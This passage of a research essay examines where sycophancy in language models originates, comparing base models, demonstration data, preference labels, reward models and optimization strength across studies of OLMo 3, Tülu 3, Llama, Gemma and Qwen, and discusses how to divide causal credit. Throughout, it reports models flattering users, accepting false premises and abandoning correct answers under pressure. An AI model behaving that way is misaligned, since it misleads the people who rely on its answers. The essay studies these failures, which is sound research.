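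How much of an inherited tendency survives also depends on the subject of the later training data. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a Llama model that had received extra training on synthetic text about compassion and trained it further on either coding data or general helpfulness data. On English questions about the treatment of animals, the version trained on coding scored 32 percentage points higher than the version trained on helpfulness. All versions began with the same compassionate tendency, so knowing that it was inherited would not be enough to predict how much of it a finished assistant keeps.

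### The same labels in different reward models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examines how swapping the base model affects reward models, which are trained on preference labels. The researchers began with ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They gave the models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores each model assigned to possible one-word answers.

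Psychologists have compiled lists of words about agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family"). The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect the models' preferences. These preferences are relative, since the ten highest-scoring words for a Llama reward model still included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). For Gemma, the averages were 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

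The public models came from several developers and had not all been trained on the same data, so the researchers trained their own Llama and Gemma reward models with identical preference pairs and settings. In a run on about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. Training on the same labels then narrowed it, as the Gemma model began to score words such as "choice" higher and the Llama model did the same for "families". About a third of the way through training, the rankings settled and some of the gap remained.

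More data reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate it. That amount is not enough for every base model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and a gap remained after the same amount of training. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That developer had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

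The researchers' own reward models started from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already post-trained, so the difference could have come from the companies' instruction data. But the purely pretrained versions showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion words. Pretraining is therefore the more likely source, although these base models differ in more than their training text.

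Nobody asked people to rank the same words, so the experiments cannot show which model is biased relative to human preferences. Llama's reward model may score "freedom" too high, Gemma's may score "love" too high, or both may be off. The test may also exaggerate the problem. Most preference datasets probably contain few requests to name the greatest thing in one word, so the labels probably constrain the scores less here than on ordinary questions.

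### Two sources in one training signal

A reward model's score is a single number that reflects both the raters' preferences and the base model's. If one answer scores 0.4 higher than another, the scores alone are not enough to tell how much of that gap came from the raters' labels.

Suppose raters are evenly divided between the friendly answer to the brain question and the correction. Two reward models are trained on their labels, but because their base models differ, one scores the friendly answer 0.2 higher and the other scores the correction 0.2 higher. If an assistant starts out agreeing 20% of the time, training at β = 10 with the first reward model raises agreement to 65%, and training with the second lowers it to 3%. A researcher who swapped only the labels would not discover why the two resulting assistants differ, because both learned from the same labels.

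The base model can also influence training twice when the policy and the reward model share it, because it sets the policy's starting probabilities and influences the reward model's scores. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reinforcement learning works better with this pairing, so developers have a practical reason to use it. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that are more probable under the base model, training exaggerates the base model's habits just as typicality bias does, even if no rater prefers familiar text.

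How much of this happens in practice is unknown. In the Llama and Gemma experiments, the researchers did not use the reward models to train assistants. Real reward scores may also not follow the base model's probabilities as closely. A direct test would be to train copies of the same policy using reward models that were built from different base models but trained on the same labels.

### When do a model's opinions change?

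Some researchers test a model repeatedly during post-training instead of comparing only finished versions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

They also used a crossed design here, training each base model separately on demonstrations from WildChat and from Alpaca. The results suggest that the shifts came from the dataset. On immigration, WildChat made both the Llama and the Qwen models more neutral, while Alpaca made them more supportive. For the smaller Llama model, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised that probability by one point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15.

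The models largely reproduced the stances in their training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive. Language models, not people, wrote the answers in both datasets. WildChat's came from GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues suspect that its cautious style explains the neutrality. The new models' opinions therefore came from post-training data, and at least some of those opinions probably originated in an earlier model's post-training.

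The researchers then added preference training with UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF and report that it changed the models' stances little or not at all. But on climate change, support rose by 20 points with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and by 27 points with SimPO, a relative of direct preference optimization. Both increases were larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration, although the topics differ.

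Where the effect was small, it was probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took similar positions and differed more in style. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write two opposing answers to each of 9,453 prompts and always labelled the same side as better. With this data, direct preference optimization changed stances substantially. It strengthened positions the model had already learned from demonstrations, but moved the model only partway towards positions it had not learned. PPO still changed the smaller Llama's support for immigration by no more than two points, although a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. Preference labels can therefore change a model's opinions if the candidate answers express different opinions and the training method allows large enough changes.

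Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found something similar with larger models. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, they gave two pretrained Gemini models only the demonstration stage of post-training. On a range of safety tests, the results looked very similar to those of the production versions, which had also gone through the rest of post-training. The researchers limit this conclusion to Gemini.

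Finding the training stage responsible for a trait does not identify the responsible examples. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, reports that removing demonstrations with an undesirable trait often does surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model. A developer who traced sycophancy to the demonstrations might therefore delete every answer that flatters a user and still train a sycophantic assistant.

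### A study that points back to the base model

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied something closer to sycophancy. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks an expert how it tasted. The model chooses what the expert would say from eight options, such as a blunt word or a softer negation like "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight the model gives to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind.

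Murthy and colleagues trained each combination of two base models (Qwen and Llama) and two feedback datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) with both PPO and direct preference optimization. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of preference training. HH-RLHF tended to increase the weight on kindness, and UltraFeedback the weight on information. But Qwen generally remained more focused on information than Llama on either dataset. They conclude that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the feedback dataset or the training method.

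This matches the reward model experiments, in which labels moved the models but did not fully erase the difference between them. It fits less well with Bhatia and colleagues, whose models quickly took on the stances in their demonstrations. The starting points may explain some of the mismatch. Murthy and colleagues began with models that Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained, so the persistent difference between "base models" includes the effects of each company's demonstrations and preference data. Before the experiment began, those demonstrations could have had the large effect that Bhatia and colleagues observed.

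The PPO runs also could not fully separate the influence of the two feedback datasets, because they all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, whose training data included parts of both. ArmoRM is also one of the six Llama-based reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, so Qwen was learning from scores that may have reflected some of Llama's preferences. On one measure, how informative rather than kind the speaker wants to seem, PPO brought all four combinations of model and dataset to about the same value, while direct preference optimization left a gap between Qwen and Llama. The shared reward model could have caused that convergence, though the study did not test this.

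### How often a model gives in, and on which questions

The most detailed tracking study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), tested 741 saved model versions, most from before post-training, drawn from 30 open training histories. Each test began with a short moral scenario, such as someone replacing chocolate chips with peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", and had the user disagree. They then measured how much more often the model abandoned that verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

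In most of the training histories, models already gave in before post-training. Between then and release, the rate at which they gave in typically changed by about 11 percentage points, up for some models and down for others. This supports the view that post-training adjusts sycophancy more often than it creates it. One exception was the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, whose rate stayed low until it learned from demonstrations and then rose from 10 to 27 points. Giving in on this test also differs from agreeing with a false belief, because the researchers planted both verdicts for every account, and giving in sometimes corrected a bad verdict.

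The base model, however, was a poor predictor of which questions a model gave in on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for a released model from its earlier versions, after accounting for answers that changed without any pressure. For released models that had learned from demonstrations, using the base model removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error. For the smaller Tülu 3 model, using the version saved after preference training removed 85%, while using a model from the same base with different post-training removed 19%. Two assistants can therefore inherit a similar overall readiness to give in, yet one may accept the brain myth and resist a false claim about diets while the other does the reverse.

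This seems to conflict with Itzhak and colleagues, who found that the base model mattered more than the dataset even for individual scenarios, but the two studies made different comparisons. Huang and Cai compared different post-training on the same base model, and did not test whether the same post-training on another base model would have produced a closer match. They also removed the influence of answers that were unstable without pressure. That influence could account for some of the similarity that Itzhak and colleagues measured.

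Huang and Cai's results also make swaps of base models harder to interpret. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the effect of a user's disagreement jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added instruction data to the last part of pretraining. The base model they released already included that change. Researchers who used it in a crossed experiment would attribute its sycophancy to pretraining, although the sycophancy grew sharply when the model began training on examples of how an assistant answers.

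## Which comparisons could separate the sources, and can their shares be added up?

To avoid mistakes like this, researchers need to know exactly what differs between the models they compare. The table lists eight comparisons that could help explain why an assistant accepts the brain myth.

| Comparison | What it varies | What it holds fixed | What a difference would show | What it would leave open |
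|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after post-training | All of post-training | Pretraining and the test | How much the tendency grew or shrank | Which ingredient changed it, and whether the base model could do the test |
| Same answer pairs, other raters or guidelines | Who labels the pairs, or under what instructions | Prompts, answers and training method | That the tendency depends on these raters' taste or on company policy | Anything both sets of labels have in common |
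| Random or reversed labels | Whether the labels carry a preference, or which way it points | Prompts, answers and training method | How much of the change depends on which answer won | What it was about the winning answers that mattered |
| Same raters, different candidate answers | The answers on offer | Raters, guidelines and prompts | That the choice of answers shaped the labels | What raters would make of answers nobody offered |
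| Same reward, rising β | Optimization pressure | Starting model and reward model | How much of the tendency's strength comes from the pressure | Whether the reward matches the raters' views |
| People choosing the best of N directly | Who does the choosing | Starting model, N and the answers | Where the reward model departs from people | Errors that arise when training changes the model's weights |
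| Raters answering the test questions themselves | Who answers, a person or the model | The questions | Whether the raters show the tendency | Whether they would want it in an assistant |
| Pretraining on text from before chatbots | Model-written text in pretraining | Model size, design and post-training | How much earlier assistants passed on through the web | Other differences between older and newer text |

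### Opposite conclusions about one model

The before-and-after comparison is the most common, because researchers can run it on published models without training anything. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave three sycophancy tests to successive versions of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After training on demonstrations, the models were on average already about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of the sycophancy.

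Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about one of these models in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. When a user challenged a correct answer, OLMo 3 switched to a wrong one 12% of the time after training on demonstrations and 32% of the time after direct preference optimization. Yang and colleagues also tested how often users could talk the model out of a correct answer, but found that the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

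The tests differed in ways that could explain this. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that every model had first answered correctly, and short challenges such as "Are you sure?". Yang and colleagues used maths and medical questions, with rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations. If a model already gives in to strong pressure 60% of the time, training may not change that rate much, even if it makes the model much more likely to give in to mild objections.

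Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out a more general problem. How often a model changes its answer depends on how far the user moves it and on how firmly it held the answer to begin with. They measure the two separately:

gap = log probability of the model's own answer − log probability of the suggested answer

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

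The model adopts the suggestion only if the user's push is at least as large as the original gap. With a gap of 1 and a push of 2, it adopts the suggestion. If training widens the gap to 3, it no longer does, although the push is still 2.

Yao and colleagues used this method on 13 versions of models from five training histories. Every base model already moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further if the claim came from a professor than from someone unreliable. The tendency to drop an answer because the user objected was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained version. But in Yang and colleagues' study, the base models gave in to rebuttals more often than the post-trained versions did. These base models also produced more malformed answers, which the researchers tried to filter out.

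Of these tests, the one Yang and colleagues call framing is closest to the brain question. It measures whether an answer accepts or challenges an assumption in the user's message. Base models already accepted most such assumptions, and later training changed this little in most models. Emotional validation of the user rose sharply after training on demonstrations. An assistant that accepts the myth and praises the user's curiosity may therefore have inherited its acceptance from the base model and learned the praise in post-training.

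### When changing the labels changes the model

Blank and colleagues also ran a version of the reversed-label comparison. About half of OLMo 3's preference pairs were labeled without a rater. In these pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in when challenged. Training on these pairs raised the rate at which the trained model gave in from 12% to 35%, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%.

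The labels clearly drove the increase, but they did not reward agreement in any obvious way. Blank and colleagues had a language model read OLMo 3's preference pairs. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time. Only 11 examples in the dataset showed a user correcting a fact. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible did not solve the problem.

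Their explanation is that this kind of training teaches the difference between the chosen and the rejected answers. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is:

score = log (probability of the answer from the chosen model ÷ its probability from the rejected model)

This rewards the trained model for resembling the larger Qwen model and differing from the smaller one, even in habits that no single pair displays. Across 15 models trained on different pairings, the log ratio of the sycophancy rates of the two models that wrote the answers accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy. Training that only imitated the chosen answers produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy.

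Changing the candidate answers had a large effect in Tülu 3 too. Training on its official preference data slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, preference training more than doubled sycophancy.

A rule assigned these labels according to which model wrote each response, so the experiments are not direct evidence about human raters, but something similar could happen with people. Raters who compare a strong model with a weak one will mostly choose the strong one for its quality. The trained model might then pick up the strong model's readiness to give in, even though the raters never saw it.

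### Letting people replace the reward model

If people and a reward model choose from the same answers, any difference in their choices can't come from the starting model. A researcher could draw 16 answers to the brain question, have people and the reward model each pick one, and repeat this for many prompts. If people mostly pick corrections and the reward model mostly picks agreement, the reward model does not accurately reflect their preferences.

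The comparison is sensitive to errors about the best answers. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N weights an answer roughly by u^(N−1), where u is the share of the model's answers that it outscores. At N = 16, an answer that beats 90% of the others is about 6,700 times as likely to win as one that beats half of them. So a reward model can agree with people on ordinary pairs and still choose badly among 16 answers. People also get tired of reading 16 answers, so they may choose less carefully than they would between two.

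A developer could separate raters' own preferences from the effect of its instructions by having the same people label the same pairs twice, putting helpfulness first one time and truthfulness first the other. InstructGPT's raters used both priorities, but at different stages. The difference between models trained on each set of labels would measure the effect of the instructions. To test whether ignorance of the facts matters, the developer could let half the raters look up the claim they are judging.

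Asking raters the test questions is cheaper, but their answers are easier to misinterpret. A rater who would go along with a friend's mistaken belief about the brain might still want an assistant to tell the truth, so researchers need to ask both what the rater would say and what the assistant should say. One of the tests Yang and colleagues used includes a human baseline of answers people wrote to the same requests for advice. Those people were not the raters, so the baseline can't show whether the models learned the tendency from their raters.

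### Which results would justify each label?

Suppose the base model accepts the myth in 20 of 100 answers. If the finished assistant also accepts it in about 20, and the base model could do the test properly, the tendency is inherited. Researchers should also check the versions in between for changes that cancelled each other out. If the same model, pretrained only on text from before chatbots existed, accepted the myth in just five answers, the tendency would still be inherited, but most of it would have come from text that chatbots wrote or influenced.

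If the finished assistant accepts the myth 40 times, the tendency is amplified, whatever the cause.

To call it selected, researchers would have to show that the raters' preferences caused the rise in agreement. If they did, agreement should stay near 20 with random labels and fall below 20 with reversed ones. New raters should also prefer the friendly answer to an equally friendly correction, and agreement should go up when people choose directly among the base model's answers.

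Optimization generated the tendency if agreement falls when people choose answers directly but rises when the reward model chooses from the same answers. The same is true if agreement rises just as much with random labels, as the Qwen model's use of Python did with random rewards. If separate reward models for two groups of raters both favour corrections, but one trained on their pooled labels favours agreement, then the pooling caused the tendency to agree.

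Some results fit two sources. A rise from 20 to 40, taken alone, could be selected or optimization-generated. So could a large effect from reversing the preference labels, because reversal shows only that something about the winning answers mattered. In OLMo 3, reversing the labels changed the model enormously, although the original labels had mostly disfavored false agreement.

A bias can be both inherited and new, as when strong optimization pressure exaggerates a mild preference among the raters. Repeating the training at several values of β would help to confirm this. If the model chooses between a friendly answer and a correction, the reweighting formula predicts that the log-odds of agreeing rise linearly with β, with a slope equal to the gap between the two answers' reward scores. If 55% of raters prefer the friendly answer, a slope of about 0.2 means that the reward model matches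 their preference, while a slope of 1 means that it greatly exaggerates it.

### Eleven points or thirty-eight?

When both the base model and the labels matter, we can ask how much each contributed. Suppose base model A accepts the myth 2% of the time, base model B accepts it 50% of the time, and training on the same labels multiplies the odds of acceptance by e², or about 7.4, in both.

| | Without the labels | With the labels |
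|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 2% | 13% |
| Base model B | 50% | 88% |

Model A without the labels and model B with them are 86 points apart. If we add the labels first and then change the base model, the labels account for 11 points and the base model for 75. If we change the base model first, the labels account for 38 points and the base model for 48. Both calculations are correct, and the table gives no reason to prefer either order.

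We can also divide the difference by starting from the finished assistant and removing one ingredient at a time. Removing the labels from B lowers agreement by 38 points. Replacing B with A while keeping the labels lowers it by 75. These effects add up to 113 points, more than the whole difference, because each includes some agreement that occurs only when both ingredients are present.

The problem disappears on the log-odds scale. The labels add 2 to the log-odds of either model, and changing from A to B adds 3.9 with or without the labels, so the labels contribute about a third of the total whichever change comes first. Huang and Cai compare individual questions in log-odds for a related reason, because the same effect looks smaller as a percentage when a model almost never or almost always gives in.

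But log-odds don't measure how many users will get a false answer. In every 100 conversations, the labels add 11 false answers with A and 38 with B. The effects add up in log-odds only because the example assumes the labels affect both models equally on that scale. If each developer built the reward model from its own base model, the score gaps could differ, and the order would matter in log-odds too.

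A standard way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced this rule in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players in a game. Here it attributes about 25 points to the labels and about 61 to the base model, for a total of 86.

The Shapley answer counts every order of adding the ingredients equally, which is a rule for dividing credit, not a fact about the models that researchers could discover. It also depends on how researchers list the ingredients. Suppose the labels' effect comes equally from the choice of raters and from the guidelines, each of which multiplies the odds by e. Counting these as two ingredients instead of one lowers their combined share from 24.6 points to 22.5, although all the models behave exactly as before.

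### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin described the same problem for genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). He imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. If one lays all the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, comparing the volumes of bricks and mortar wouldn't show who contributed more.

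Part of Yang and colleagues' case against demonstrations has this weakness. They found an internal direction in each model that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. On average, preference data activated it about as strongly as demonstrations did in SmolLM3, more strongly in OLMo 3, and less strongly in Tülu 3. Because the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many demonstrations as preference examples, Yang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations exposed the models to more sycophancy. But in preference training, a model learns from the contrast between two answers, so the amount of text is a poor measure of the training's effect. Yang and colleagues also measured that contrast, and found that chosen answers activated the direction more than rejected ones did in all three models. They caution that none of these measurements proves causation.

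Researchers often try to get around the problem by measuring how much of the variation in a population each cause explains. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on which population they study. In a collection with equal numbers of the four models in the table, the base model explains 83% of the variance in agreement and the labels explain 13%. If 19 in 20 of the models use base model B, the labels explain 64% and the base model 34%, even though the labels still affect each model in the same way.

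Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variation. If 19 in 20 developers use base model A, and half of them train on the labels, the standard deviation of agreement is about 15 points. If all the developers switch to B, the base model no longer varies, but the standard deviation rises to 19 points because training on the labels changes B's agreement more.

Instead of shares of variance, Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction, the geneticists' term for the outcomes of each combination of genes and environment. The table of base models and labels is a very small example. Shares of variance describe the causes properly only when each cause has the same effect whatever the other causes are. This is true in the example when effects are measured in log-odds, but not when they are measured in percentages.

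Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, agrees that analysis of variance is a bad guide to interventions, but argues that we can still measure the strength of interacting causes, even in a single case. The definition compares the outcome with what would have happened under a stated alternative:

strength of a cause = outcome with the cause − outcome with the alternative, in the same background conditions

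Northcott's example is a farmer who can afford either better fertilizer or a better breed of plant. One fertilizer upgrade would add 7.5 units of height, compared with 2.5 for a partial change of breed. But a smaller fertilizer upgrade would add only 3 units, compared with 5 for a complete change of breed. So the farmer has to know which upgrades are available before asking which cause is stronger.

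By this definition, the labels have a strength of 11 points with base model A and 38 with B. These are answers to two different questions, so they don't conflict. Northcott defends the idea of measuring a cause's strength but gives up on finding one correct division of credit. Northcott's reply also explains why some comparisons seem meaningless. A plant with no genes and a plant with no environment would both have a height of zero, so compared with its complete absence, each cause is responsible for the plant's whole height. Similarly, an assistant with no pretraining would have no opinions about the brain, but that doesn't show that pretraining caused all of its sycophancy.

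Measuring such a difference also doesn't explain it. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's examples for failing to distinguish effects from measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to get from the effects to the factors. A farmer can see that one variety of wheat grows taller without knowing which genes are responsible. Similarly, a developer who knows that B agrees more often than A still doesn't know which pretraining documents to remove.

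### Should developers look for the origin or the remedy?

Given these difficulties, a developer might ask only which change would remove a bias, not where it came from. Lewontin's article supports this approach by noting that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0, meaning that genetic differences account for all its variation in a population, and yet a simple change in the environment could alter it completely. This is how some inherited metabolic disorders can be cured.

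In a similar example from language models, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that Qwen and Llama models wrote much less varied stories after post-training. To remedy this, they added a short description of the content to each document during pretraining. The model learned to produce these descriptions before writing, and post-training did not change that skill. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety with the base model. The loss of variety appeared in post-training, but the remedy required changes to both stages.

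A remedy may not require any training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) addresses models' reuse of names such as Elara and Elias. The model writes a story with blanks for the names and suggests several sets of names, and a program favours names it has rarely seen. Across 20 models, this reduced the chance that two characters had the same name from 7.3% to 0.4%, and it did not require knowing why any of the models overused particular names.

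Sometimes developers have to look for a remedy before they have an explanation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that language-model judges and several detectors found hardly any sign of sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference data, so the researchers looked for ways to change what the model learns from that data. Blank and colleagues do offer an explanation, which suggests the simple precaution of taking the chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

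The argument for studying origins is strongest when a developer is about to train another model, because a filter on the finished assistant won't stop the next one from learning the same habit. If the developer knows that the habit depends on which models wrote the preference data, it can estimate the risk before training. The relationship that Blank and colleagues found might allow this, though they tested it only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A model's history also helps to predict where it will fail. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, Huang and Cai used the version from the previous training stage to pick the questions on which the finished model would give in most, and 90% of their picks were right. When they used a different assistant trained from the same base model, only 50% were right.

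Treating one symptom of a bias can also just shift the bias to other outputs. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave the models a list of forbidden names, the models began to overuse other names, and the share of names held by real people fell by more than half. A developer who measured only the forbidden names would have thought the problem was solved.

The source of a bias also seems to matter for responsibility. Yang and colleagues argue that if demonstrations cause most sycophancy, developers' choices of data may be more to blame than human preferences. This distinction is too sharp, because developers also choose the raters, the guidelines, the candidate answers and β. Even if preference training caused all of the sycophancy, developers would have made most of the decisions behind it.

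Models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this earlier influence. As a preliminary check, they examined the Reddit comments in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The comments activated the sycophancy direction less than either the demonstrations or the preference data did. This is some reason to doubt that human-written text is the main source, but Reddit comments differ from chatbot answers in many other ways.

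To assign responsibility, it makes more sense to ask who could have foreseen the problem and prevented it at a reasonable cost than to calculate percentage shares, which would not settle the matter. That question is about specific alternatives of the kind Northcott describes. If an assistant is already misleading people, fixing it should come before researching the problem's origin. That research is worth the expense if the developer plans to reuse the same raters, data or models.

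### What researchers can already test

Several of the comparisons are possible now. OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 come with their training data and saved versions from each training stage. So does Tülu 3, except that Meta has not published the pretraining text of its base model, Llama 3.1. Anyone with modest computing resources can test these versions before and after each stage. They can also generate several answers from these versions and have people and a public reward model choose between them.

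Testing random labels, reversed labels, new candidate answers or different values of β requires retraining only the preference stage, which takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. Blank and colleagues trained dozens of models for their experiments.

Relabelling is limited more by human time than by computation. In one set of experiments, it took at least 75,000 pairs to produce as much sycophancy as OLMo 3's full preference stage. If three people judged each pair and took a minute each time, relabelling that many would take 3,750 hours. Having one person choose the best of 16 answers to each of 500 prompts would take about 67 hours at 30 seconds per answer, and would require no model training. OLMo 3's preference labels came from a rule or from a GPT model, so either experiment would add human judgments that the original pipeline lacked.

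The hardest comparison requires pretraining a model on text from before chatbots. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different collections of text but rejected this as "costly and unrealistic".

A substitute that takes less compute is to start from a version saved partway through pretraining. OLMo 3's tendency to give in rose sharply when its developers added instruction data. Researchers could take the version from just before that point, finish its pretraining with and without the data, and then give both versions the same post-training. This would show how much of the finished assistant's sycophancy depends on the examples of assistant behaviour in that data, although chatbot text from the earlier web pages would still affect both versions.
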